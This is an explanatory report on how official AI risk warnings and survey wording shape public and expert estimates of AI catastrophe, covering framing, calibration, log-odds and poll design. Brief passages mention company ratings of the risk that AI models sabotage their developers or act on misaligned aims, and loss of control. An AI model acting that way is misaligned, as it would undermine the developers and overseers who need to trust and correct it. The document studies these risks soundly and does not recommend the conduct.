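# How Official Warnings Affect Public Estimates of AI Risk

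## What is official risk framing, and what would an accurate public estimate of AI danger be?

Lawmakers, government agencies and artificial intelligence (AI) companies now publish warnings about AI's dangers, and they can word the same danger in more than one way. In a September 2025 conversation, an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, for his "p(doom)", the field's slang for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. According to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025), he put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25% and the chance that they go "really, really well" at 75%. Both figures express the same forecast, but listeners who remember only one of them may form quite different ideas of how dangerous AI is, depending on which one they remember.

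An official warning is a statement about AI danger that lawmakers, a government agency or an AI company make in their own name. Amodei answering a question on stage is a borderline case. Framing is the wording, emphasis or comparison a speaker chooses to describe a risk. Researchers want to know whether framing changes the public's estimates of the danger, by how much, and whether it brings them closer to the truth. The last question is hard to answer for AI because nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe.

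### Equivalence framing and emphasis framing

Druckman (2001), in *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence*, distinguishes two kinds of frame. A frame in communication is the words and emphasis a speaker chooses, and a frame in thought is what a person treats as relevant. A framing effect occurs when a speaker's frame changes what a listener treats as relevant.

Equivalence framing puts the same fact in different words or numbers. For example, TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* restates Amodei's 25% as "one-in-four odds". Amodei's own pairing of a 25% chance of AI going badly with a 75% chance of it going well is a looser case, because the two are equivalent only if there is no middling outcome, which a listener could reasonably doubt.

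In the best-known experiment on equivalence framing, as Druckman describes it, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease outbreak that would kill 600 and offered them two programs. One group read that program A would save 200 people, while program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In that group, 72% chose A. Another group read the same options described in terms of deaths, with 400 people dying under A and a one-third chance that nobody would die under B. Only 22% of that group chose A. The experimenters gave both groups the probabilities, and the wording changed which program people preferred, so the result gives only indirect reason to expect that rewording an AI warning will change anyone's estimate of the danger.

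Emphasis framing stresses some true facts about a subject over others. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), a state law on the most powerful AI models, opens with findings that could support opposite frames. The legislature found that AI could bring advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science. It also recorded concern that advanced systems could pose catastrophic risks, including AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. A press release that reported only one of these findings could still be accurate.

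Comparisons work in a similar way. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment research team at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a figure like that can, inside a lab, be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Axios then compared it to an aircraft maker's head of safety giving a one in ten chance that the next generation of planes ends in catastrophe, and most people would refuse to board one of those planes.

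Brugman (2025) reports in *Equivalence and emphasis frames* that about nine in ten of the frames tested in political-communication experiments are emphasis frames. An emphasis frame carries information, so someone whose estimate rises after reading about biological attacks may have learned something. Even an equivalent rewording can carry information. Brugman notes that a speaker who says two-thirds of voters support a policy, rather than that one-third oppose it, hints at their own position. So a reader who grows more worried because a company chose to publicize the 25% is not necessarily making a mistake.

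### What laws, agencies and companies use risk language for

A hazard is something that can cause harm, while a risk is how probable and how severe that harm is. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), an evidence review that governments initiated at a 2023 summit, makes the same distinction. For example, an AI model that can explain how to grow a pathogen is a hazard. The size of the risk depends on who asks, whether the safeguards hold and how many people could die.

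Lawmakers use risk language mainly to assign duties. The European Union's AI Act defines risk as probability combined with severity (European Commission, *Article 3*), and its rules get stricter as the risk rises (Bundesnetzagentur, *Risk levels*). Spam filters face few rules or none. California's law, signed in 2025, defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. Large developers must publish how they assess and manage such risks, and the law bans materially false or misleading statements about them. The definition is used to assign these duties and gives no probability, so citizens who take "catastrophic" as a forecast are reading in something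 the legislature did not include.

Even a legal definition of risk that mentions probability may not specify which event the probability refers to. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that the chance of harm from one AI interaction can be tiny while the chance that some interaction causes harm during the year is much higher. Suppose the chance per interaction is 1 in 100 million and people have 100 million independent interactions in a year. The chance of at least one harm that year is then 1 − (1 − 1/100,000,000)^100,000,000, or about 63%, and an official could truthfully publish either this figure or the per-interaction one.

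Agencies and expert panels write chiefly to inform. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), for example, makes no specific policy recommendations. It is not strictly an agency statement, since according to its disclaimer it need not represent the views of the governments behind it, but British and Indian ministers wrote forewords and the UK's AI Security Institute helps run the secretariat. One of its key findings is that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after testing "could not rule out" that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That phrase describes the limits of the tests, and it is consistent with either a 1% or a 40% probability that the models could give such help.

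AI companies also use risk language to justify their own decisions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rated the risk of sabotage by the company's own models "very low but not negligible". The company used this and similar ratings to argue that continuing to develop and deploy AI passed a societal cost-benefit test. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that in August the company raised its rating for misalignment (models acting on aims their developers would reject) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low". According to the blogger thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company said its specific claims supported "very low", but it chose "low" because its uncertainty had grown. The rating therefore reflects both how likely the company thinks harm is and how sure it is of that estimate.

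The speakers also use the same terms differently. In its February report, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats or the destabilization of global systems, and that it addresses statutory definitions, such as California's, elsewhere. The term can therefore refer to harms as different as 51 serious injuries and the end of civilization.

### Calibration

An outside reviewer can audit the argument behind a rating, as the nonprofit evaluator METR (2026) did for one of Anthropic's February ratings. Checking the rating against events is a separate task, and the standard way to do it is to measure calibration, the match between the probabilities people give and how often the events happen. A group that gives a 20% chance to each of 50 events is calibrated at that level if about 10 of them happen (0.20 × 50 = 10). If 25 happen, the group was underestimating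 the probability. Some variation is due to chance. If the events are independent, the standard deviation is √(50 × 0.2 × 0.8), or roughly 2.8, so a count of 8 or 12 is no evidence against the group.

Calibration is also a limited measure of accuracy, because a person can be calibrated without knowing which events will happen. For example, if a fifth of all events of some kind happen, a person who answers "20%" every time will be calibrated.

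An unprecedented AI catastrophe would be a single event, so estimates of its probability can't be checked by counting outcomes across many similar cases. If it happened, that alone would not show that an estimate of 20% was right or that an estimate of 2% was wrong, and if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to check. The absence of a catastrophe so far does not settle the probability either. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* points out that a frequentist, who bases probability on observed frequencies, may argue that an event absent from the data has probability 0. A Bayesian starts from a prior, an initial judgment of how plausible each probability is, and revises it as evidence arrives, which gives a probability above zero even for something nobody has seen.

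The prior determines how far above zero the estimate should be. Suppose ten years pass without a catastrophe. A Bayesian who began by treating every yearly probability from 0 to 100% as equally plausible will now estimate a 1 in 12 chance of a catastrophe next year, about 8%. A Bayesian whose prior was equivalent to 1,000 imagined years with one catastrophe will estimate 1 in 1,010, about 0.1%. Their estimates differ by a factor of more than 80 after the same ten years.

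### Stand-ins for the true frequency

Researchers cannot observe how often AI causes disaster, so they compare public belief with a benchmark estimate. Expert opinion is the obvious choice. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk, uses a 2023 survey of AI researchers as its benchmark for the probability of disaster.

Experts disagree widely about the danger of AI. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites one researcher whose estimate is 99% and another whose estimate is effectively zero. ASIS International, a security professionals' body, relays a similar finding from the 2026 safety report that experts disagree about loss of control, which some call implausible. Nearly any public estimate would fall within such a range, so the benchmark has to be an average or a median,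 and an average depends on who answers. Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses. Most of the safety researchers who responded came through a single fellowship program. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with AI safety concepts. Unfamiliarity may make people less concerned, or people who already worry may be more likely to read the literature.

People can check whether their estimates of AI risk are internally consistent without relying on experts. The chance of extinction from AI by 2035 cannot exceed the chance by 2100, and neither can exceed the chance of extinction from all causes by the same date. Someone who estimates a 10% chance this decade and 12% this century is consistent, but must think that a world that survives the decade faces only about a 2% chance over the following 70 years. Consistency doesn't make an estimate accurate, though, since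 a person can be consistent while being certain that AI will cause a catastrophe or certain that it won't.

Researchers can also test people on questions that will be settled sooner, such as how many critical safety incidents will appear in the first annual summary that California's Office of Emergency Services must produce from 2027. A common way to score a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. A forecast of 20% scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it does not, and a lower average is better. Of the substitutes, only this one checks forecasts against real outcomes, but those outcomes do not include extinction. Two forecasters could give the same answer to every question that resolves by 2028, and so earn the same scores, while their estimates of extinction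 risk differed by a factor of ten.

### Percentage points and log-odds

Even with an agreed benchmark, the size of the public's error depends on how it is measured. If the benchmark were 5%, a figure used here only for illustration, a reader who estimated 50% would be 45 percentage points too high, and a reader who estimated 1 in 10 million would be about 5 points too low. Measured in percentage points, the first reader's error is about nine times as large.

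The alternative is to compare odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so 5% is odds of 1 to 19. On a log-odds scale the error of an estimate *p* against a benchmark *b* is

error = | log₁₀( p / (1 − p) ) − log₁₀( b / (1 − b) ) |

The error is the difference, in powers of ten, between the two probabilities expressed as odds. An error of 1 means the reader's odds are off by a factor of ten, and an error of 2 means they are off by a factor of a hundred.

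| Reader's estimate | Error in percentage points | Error in log-odds (base 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45 | 1.3 |
| 15% | 10 | 0.5 |
| 0.5% | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 in 10 million | 5 | 5.7 |

On the log-odds scale, the dismissive reader is far more wrong, with odds too low by a factor of about 500,000, while the alarmed reader's are too high by a factor of 19. The choice of scale can also decide whether a warning seems to work. A reader who moves from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1,000 has moved 4 units of log-odds but only 0.1 of a percentage point, which no ordinary poll would detect, whereas a reader who moves from 50% to 40% has moved 10 percentage points but less than 0.2 units of log-odds.

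The better scale depends on the question. Percentage points suit decisions such as how much money to spend, because the expected loss grows in proportion to the probability. Log-odds suit judging whether somebody has grasped that the danger is real at all. But on the log-odds scale, an answer of exactly 0% gives an infinite error, so researchers must replace it with a small number of their own choosing. Which reader is further off also depends on the benchmark. If the right figure were 1 in 100,000, the log-odds errors would be 5 for the reader who answered 50% and 2 for the reader who answered 1 in 10 million.

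### Experiments and polls

A randomized survey experiment assigns people by chance to read different texts and then compares their answers. Random assignment should make the groups alike on average in age, politics and prior worry, so any difference too large for luck must come from the texts. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) illustrates the procedure. Participants answered questions about AI, read a briefing packet and answered again. Each of four packets described one of two types of AI system in either human-like or plain language. A fifth, "Doomsday", contained articles on severe, large-scale risks. The researchers included it to learn whether a single reading session could shift opinion detectably. If Doomsday had had no effect, finding none from the other packets would have meant little.

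Doomsday articles differ from a plain briefing in topic, facts and tone, so a shift in readers' risk estimates shows the combined effect of all these differences. To isolate the effect of the word "catastrophic", an experimenter would have to change only that word. Participants also read the text because the survey requires it, and they usually answer minutes later. Outside a survey, people have the rest of their day to attend to, and a warning's effect may fade.

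A poll before and after a public event measures opinion under ordinary conditions, but it can't show what changed that opinion. In September 2026 a resignation post by Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives", drew over 110 million views, according to Axios. If pollsters had found higher estimates of AI danger in October than in August, the post might explain the rise, but Americans were already souring on AI over jobs, power bills and data centers. To attribute the rise to the post, pollsters would need a comparison group that missed the news, and people who missed it are probably unusual in other ways.

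The Harvard survey has a related limitation. Its respondents chose to attend, and without a comparison audience, some of the change might come from answering the same question twice. Respondents did answer separate questions about the size of the risk and its priority, which is useful because an issue's salience (how important people find it compared with other issues) can rise while their estimate of the danger stays the same.

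A single poll shows even less about the effect of wording. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in a 2023 US survey that perceived risk from AI predicted support for regulating it, but this association does not show that a warning would raise perceived risk or support for regulation.

### Overreaction, complacency and polarization

Overreaction is belief or action that rises further than the information in a warning justifies. To test for it, researchers need to know how much of a rise is justified. Bayes' rule gives the answer when the strength of the evidence is known. It multiplies a person's earlier odds by how many times more likely the evidence is if the danger is real than if it is not. A reader who starts at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and learns of evidence that is twice as likely if the danger is real should move to 2 to 19, about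 9.5%. A jump to 40% would be overreaction. Official warnings almost never come with such a ratio, but researchers can still look for cases where it is clear which way estimates should move. If people who believe the risk is 30% read an official estimate of 5%, trust it and raise their own estimate, they have overreacted. If weak and strong warnings raise estimates by the same amount, readers are probably responding to the alarm rather than the content.

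Complacency means estimating a risk as lower, or doing less about it, than the available information justifies. The reader who remains at 5% when the evidence warrants 9.5% is slightly complacent. A falling estimate is not complacent in itself, since a person who drops from 50% to 20% when the evidence warrants 5% has become more accurate.

Polarization is a widening of the gap between political groups, over time or after a message. A gap that already existed does not count. Suppose a warning raises Democrats' average estimate from 20% to 30% and Republicans' from 10% to 20%. Both groups are more worried, but the gap is still 10 points, so the groups have not polarized. If Republicans had stayed at 10%, the gap would have doubled, which is polarization even though neither group's estimate fell. The result also depends on the scale. In base-10 log-odds, the gap in the first example narrows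 from 0.35 to 0.23, so researchers have to choose the measure before looking at the data.

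## How much does the public's estimate depend on how the question is asked?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates about threats to humanity. The median graduate gave a 5% chance that humanity would go extinct by 2100 and a 2% chance that AI would cause extinction by then. In a follow-up, the institute asked people from the same sample for the same probabilities in a different form. The median answers were 1 in 15 million for extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

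The follow-up answers are lower by a factor of 750,000 for extinction from any cause and 600,000 for extinction caused by AI. No official warning or reassurance could plausibly change the public's mind that much, so most of the difference must come from the question. Researchers can only infer beliefs from answers, which also depend on the wording of the question, the answer scale and any examples respondents see. To show that a warning changed public belief, they first have to rule out changes in how the question was asked.

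### Percentages and "1 in X"

In the first survey, the graduates answered in percentages. In the follow-up, they first saw ten examples of events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning in their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They then filled in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The institute changed the number format and added the examples at the same time, so the results can't show which change mattered more.

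The answer format alone could affect the estimate. On a percentage scale, people tend to think of numbers from 1 to 99, so someone who considers extinction from AI conceivable but very unlikely may well write 1 or 2. Few people would think to write 0.000003%. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) describes evidence from outside AI that people perceive "5%" as less risky than "1 in 20". If "1 in 1,000" likewise feels more alarming than "0.1%", someone expressing a faint worry as "1 in X" would have to pick a much larger X to convey the same feeling. This is an inference, because the evidence concerns how people read numbers, not how they produce them.

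The examples could also affect answers through anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift toward a number they have just seen. The median answers of 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million are both close to the odds in the newborn-president example. Some respondents may have reasoned that extinction is less likely than a given baby becoming president. Others may have chosen a number similar to those in the examples.

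The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes the tournament it ran alongside the survey. In the comments, a reader proposed a way to separate the two explanations, the number format and the examples of rare events. One group would see the rare events written as percentages, and another would answer in "1 in X" after seeing only common events, such as a die landing on five. A complete design would have four groups, so that each number format is tested with and without the rare examples. If the examples cause the result, both groups that saw them will give tiny answers in either format.

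An employee of the institute, replying to those comments in a personal capacity, wrote that the designers had spent little time on this kind of framing effect and that its size surprised them. The employee expected it to be smaller among tournament participants, because the experts had already formed views and the skilled forecasters were used to probabilities. In a later online exchange, an author of another of the institute's reports objected to critics who cited the result as a framing effect, arguing that the problem is one of measuring very low probabilities, whereas framing is mainly about how a question is phrased. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, said in an interview published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains."

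The distinction is reasonable, and it suggests that answers about more likely events may be more reliable. But the 2% figure remains doubtful, because extinction from AI may be the sort of low-probability event that people can't put a number on. The median for AI was a similar share of the median for all causes in both formats, at 40% in the first survey and 50% in the follow-up. This comparison is rough, since a ratio of medians need not match any one person's view, but it suggests that people compare risks more consistently than they attach numbers to them.

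### Text boxes, sliders and buttons

Researchers can change people's estimates without showing any examples, just by changing how people enter their answers. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll of about 570 Americans by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. The poll asked how likely very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, is to make humanity "go extinct or be substantially disempowered". People typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button marked with a range, and those who used buttons gave substantially lower answers. The pollsters guess that the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made a low answer feel acceptable.

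Across all formats, the median was 11% and the mean was 24%. The median is several times the 2% that the graduates gave, but the AI Impacts questions should produce higher estimates because AI Impacts told people to assume that very advanced AI exists, counted disempowerment as well as extinction, and set no deadline.

The format also affected how often people changed their answers after reading a short argument about AI risk. People who used sliders changed their estimates more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to pick the same number twice without remembering it. A researcher could easily mistake that for a change of mind. In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% gave the same one. A control text, which argued only that AI might contribute a lot to music production, got much the same responses as the real arguments. AI Impacts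 calls the poll small and scrappy, so its results are more useful for illustrating noise than for measuring persuasion.

The argument from expert opinion did worst at raising estimates. A commenter pointed out that its text gave 5% as an example of the probability experts assign to extinction. That is below the median respondent's initial estimate, so some people may have moved down toward it. If so, an official warning that includes a modest probability could lower the estimates of people who were already worried, either because they anchor on the number or because they learn something from it.

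Buttons can also hide a change completely. The Harvard book-talk survey, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, offered seven ranges, the lowest of which was "under 5%", labeled "very unlikely or impossible". A person who believes 4% and a person who believes 1 in 30 million would press the same button, and the researchers' numerical analysis counts both as 2.5%. So a reader who moved from 1 in 30 million to 1 in 100, more than five units on the log-odds scale, would seem not to have moved. In the middle of the same scale, the analysis counts a shift of one button as 20 percentage points.

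### Experts' answers also depend on the wording

The institute's tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, is the source of two of the most common expert benchmarks for extinction from AI. Its 169 participants included experts in fields such as AI and biological risk, and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions over a year or two. According to a summary Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Extinction meant a fall in world population below 5,000.

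The other common benchmark is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), a late-2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The survey varied the wording of its questions, and each researcher saw only one of the first three below.

| What AI researchers estimated in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
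| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The long-run impact of AI that outperforms humans at every task is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", with the probabilities of all outcomes adding to 100% | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

Extinction from losing control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances in general, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. Yet the median for loss of control is twice as high. Grace and colleagues got the same pattern in 2022, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Perhaps a specific story makes the outcome easier to imagine. The question in the last row assumes that extremely capable AI exists and covers any extremely bad outcome. Both should push the answer up, but the question's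 mean is the lowest of the four. Respondents had to divide 100% among good and bad outcomes, which may have reminded them of the other possibilities.

The result also depends on whether one uses the mean or the median. For the first wording, the mean is more than three times the median because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. A journalist could report either as what the average AI researcher thinks.

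These wording differences changed extinction estimates by roughly a factor of two, far less than the graduates' factor of 600,000. They had a larger effect on dates. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When the question was about every occupation, the date was 2116, although an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks.

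Grace and colleagues cite the graduates' result as a reason for caution about their own survey, but suggest that technical training might limit the effect among AI researchers. They also point out that researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates, which makes it unlikely that a list of rare events would lower those estimates dramatically. This is a decent argument that the researchers' answers are stable, though they could still be wrong.

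Wording can also influence who answers. Only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues contacted took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that asking about extinction in this way inherently promotes the idea that AI poses an existential threat. If other skeptics did the same, the survey overstates the field's concern. The tournament had a similar problem. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement unusually concerned with extinction risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

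A question's assumptions and deadline can also change expert answers substantially. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, arrives by 2070. Hadshar reports that the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among superforecasters and from 2% to 6% among experts. The later question didn't restrict the cause to AI, which may explain part of the rise.

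The effect of the deadline is clearest in a separate project that Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris. The institute brought together 22 people who were either skeptical or concerned about AI risk. The skeptics put the risk by 2100 at about 0.1%, and the concerned group put it at about 25%. When the institute asked about the next 1,000 years and widened the outcome to include a collapse in population and wellbeing short of extinction, the two groups broadly agreed, with the skeptics at 30% and the concerned group at 40%.

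### How good a benchmark are the experts?

Some of the tournament's shorter-range questions now have answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores 38 of the 172 and finds that participants badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI systems would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when they did so. Across this and three other tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%.

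Participants overestimated progress in some technologies, expecting much cheaper green hydrogen and far more carbon capture than the world had by 2024. But they underestimated AI progress, which matters for the extinction figures because the same people gave higher risk estimates when told to assume AGI by 2070. If they had expected faster progress in 2022, they would probably have given higher numbers than 0.38% and 3%, though those numbers would not necessarily have been more accurate. The institute found no correlation between participants' accuracy on the short-run questions and their views of long-run risk, so the track record can't be used to decide which side to believe.

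*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of debate, with incentives for good arguments, hardly changed the forecasts of experts or superforecasters. Experts are still a better guide than the public on questions that resolve soon. The educated public sample scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the gap between the 50th and the 3rd percentile. But individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat a simple rule that predicts no change.

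The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a newer survey, a three-year panel that repeatedly questions experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Between May and June 2026, the survey asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's probability by 2100 as 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The difference between that 10% and the 3% from 2022 doesn't show that experts have become more alarmed, because the 3% was for extinction, a much rarer event, and didn't assume any pace of progress. The closest match from 2022 is the AI experts' estimate of 12% for a catastrophe of the same size, but that came from different people answering a question without scenarios.

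The same 2026 survey included a question about a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave it a 62% chance, the median superforecaster 70% and the median member of the public 35%. The public's estimate was lower than the superforecasters' for this event, but the 2022 graduates' estimate for extinction was higher, at 2% compared with 0.38%. So the public can look complacent or alarmist next to superforecasters, depending on which risk the researcher asks about.

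Readers can misinterpret the numbers from even a well-run panel. In 2025 the institute asked panelists what share of the panel would say, in 2030, that each of three scenarios (slow, moderate or rapid progress) best matched events. It initially reported the answers as the probability of each scenario. Critics pointed out that two people could both answer 30% for "slow" even if one was certain of that share and the other thought it only slightly more likely than not. The institute changed its report to describe the question it had asked.

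### Percentages, "how likely" questions and pick-one questions

Most polls ask the public to choose from verbal labels or a list of threats rather than give a number. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organization, surveyed 2,444 US adults, partly to test whether earlier results would hold with different wording. The polling firm YouGov had recently asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction, with no time limit, and 44% of Americans had answered "very" or "somewhat" likely. When Rethink Priorities asked about specific time periods, only 22% thought extinction at least "moderately likely" within 50 years, and 9% within 10 years.

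Rethink Priorities also asked people to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction from a list. Only 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war. This format shows only which cause people think is most likely. Someone who gave nuclear war a 30% chance and AI a 20% chance would choose nuclear war, as might someone who thinks AI is harmless.

Any list of threats can also suggest answers that people would not have thought of themselves. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns for awareness of these dangers, therefore asks people to write down three events that could cause human extinction within 100 years. About 7% of US respondents and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI, according to Rethink Priorities (2024), which notes that this method picks up the threats that are "top of mind". The US share later rose to 24%, according to the Observatory's *24% of the US public is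 now aware of AI xrisk*. The open question is a good measure of which threats come to mind, and the increase suggests that AI now does so more readily. But the question provides little information about how probable people think extinction is. The later sample was also only 300 people from Prolific, a website where volunteers sign up to take surveys.

| Question about extinction from AI | Who asked | Result |
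|---|---|---|
| How likely is it? (no deadline) | YouGov, 2023 | 44% say "very" or "somewhat" likely |
| How likely is it within 50 years? | Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 22% say at least "moderately likely" |
| How likely is it within 10 years? | Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 9% say at least "moderately likely" |
| Which cause of extinction is most likely? | Rethink Priorities, 2023 | 4% pick AI |
| Name three possible causes of extinction | Existential Risk Observatory | 7% of US respondents name AI, later 24% |
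| What is the percentage chance by 2100? | Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | median 2% |
| What is the chance by 2100, as "1 in X"? | Forecasting Research Institute follow-up | median 1 in 30 million |

Advocates can honestly cite the 44% to show that Americans fear extinction from AI, or the 4% to show that they don't. But comparing a YouGov figure from before a warning with a Rethink Priorities figure from after it would give no evidence that the warning had reassured anyone.

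YouGov also asked how concerned people were that AI might end the human race, and 46% were "very" or "somewhat" concerned. Rethink Priorities objects that "concerned" could describe how likely people think the outcome is, how bad it would be, or how anxious they feel. When it asked how much people worry in daily life about AI's negative effects, 72% said a little or not at all. Both results can be accurate, since a person may find something alarming when a pollster raises it but not think about it otherwise.

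### What stays the same across surveys

Polls on AI can still be useful despite this variation. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US surveys from 2026, by Pew, Gallup, Quinnipiac, the Annenberg Public Policy Center and Ipsos, which used different questions about people's general view of AI.

The answer options affected the results. Pew let people say that they were equally concerned and excited, and 37% did, while only 9% were more excited than concerned. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more good or more harm, and 34% chose good. Much of the gap between 9% and 34% comes from Pew's middle option. The negative shares were much closer, with 52% more concerned than excited in Pew's survey and 55% expecting more harm than good in Quinnipiac's. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% "extremely good".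 All five surveys found more negative views than positive ones.

Polls have sometimes differed even on whether more people expect harm or good from AI. Early in 2023, a Monmouth University poll found that 41% of Americans expected more harm than good and 9% expected more good. A few months later, Rethink Priorities got 31% for harm and 48% for good. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have led people to imagine something threatening. The samples also differed, as Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific and adjusted its results to match the population. Roser excluded polls that anyone can sign up for and used only surveys that recruit people at random. As an example of how wrong sign-up polls can be, he cites one in which a fifth of adults under 30 called the Holocaust a myth. Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, and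 only 3% of that age group agreed.

Roser's comparison also shows why trends can be hard to interpret. In 2021, about twice as many Americans were more concerned than excited about AI as were more excited than concerned, and by 2026 the ratio was more than five to one. But in 2021 Pew introduced the question with a definition of "artificial intelligence computer programs" that mentioned recognizing speech or pictures. Such mild examples may have made AI sound less worrying. The definition probably doesn't explain all of such a large change, but these polls don't show how much it explains.

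Roser's surveys are also mostly about attitudes. When 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac in September 2026 that they were very or somewhat concerned about AI threatening human survival, they weren't giving a probability. A person can, and arguably should, be very concerned about a 1% chance of extinction.

### What a survey must hold constant

To detect a real shift over time, researchers have to repeat the same question, including the event, the deadline and any assumption about AI progress. They also have to keep the same answer scale, any examples and the method of recruiting respondents. The earlier questions in the survey should stay the same too, since people who have just answered questions about AI disasters may give different estimates.

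In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute repeated a question it had asked its panel nine months earlier about how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a ten-level scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that, among people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters, and from 7.18 to 7.25 for the public. Following the same people matters because the average would also rise if those who expected little from AI left the panel, even if nobody changed their mind. Answers moved in both directions, with 15% rising by more than one level and 11% falling by as much, so interviewing only the people who raised their answers would give a very misleading picture.

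A randomized experiment on a warning can more easily avoid some of these problems, because any bias from how the question is asked affects the people who read the warning and the comparison group equally. The average estimate may be far too high or too low, but a difference between the groups is still evidence that the warning had an effect. This works only if the scale can register the change, and the Harvard survey's "under 5%" button could not do that for people near the bottom of the scale.

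When a warning contains a number, people may repeat it because it is fresh in their minds. For example, someone who reads that an AI executive sees a 25% chance of disaster may then write something near 25 on a percentage scale. To check for this, researchers can ask half of each group for a percentage and half for a "1 in X" estimate, and see whether the warning has an effect in both formats. They can also give a comparison group an unrelated text that includes the figure 25%. If that group's estimates of AI risk also move toward 25%, people are responding to the number rather than to the information about AI.

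## What have experiments on AI risk messages found?

In at least a dozen studies, participants saw messages about AI's dangers and then gave their views. Most of the studies found that the messages increased worry, usually modestly. They provide less evidence on whether the messages made people's views of the danger more accurate, because few had participants estimate a probability and hardly any used wording from a law, an agency or an AI company.

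### Do warnings about extinction distract people from present harms?

Some critics argue that warnings about human extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, deepfakes and misinformation, and that this suits technology companies. If this "distraction hypothesis" is right, an official warning about a future catastrophe could leave people complacent about present harms.

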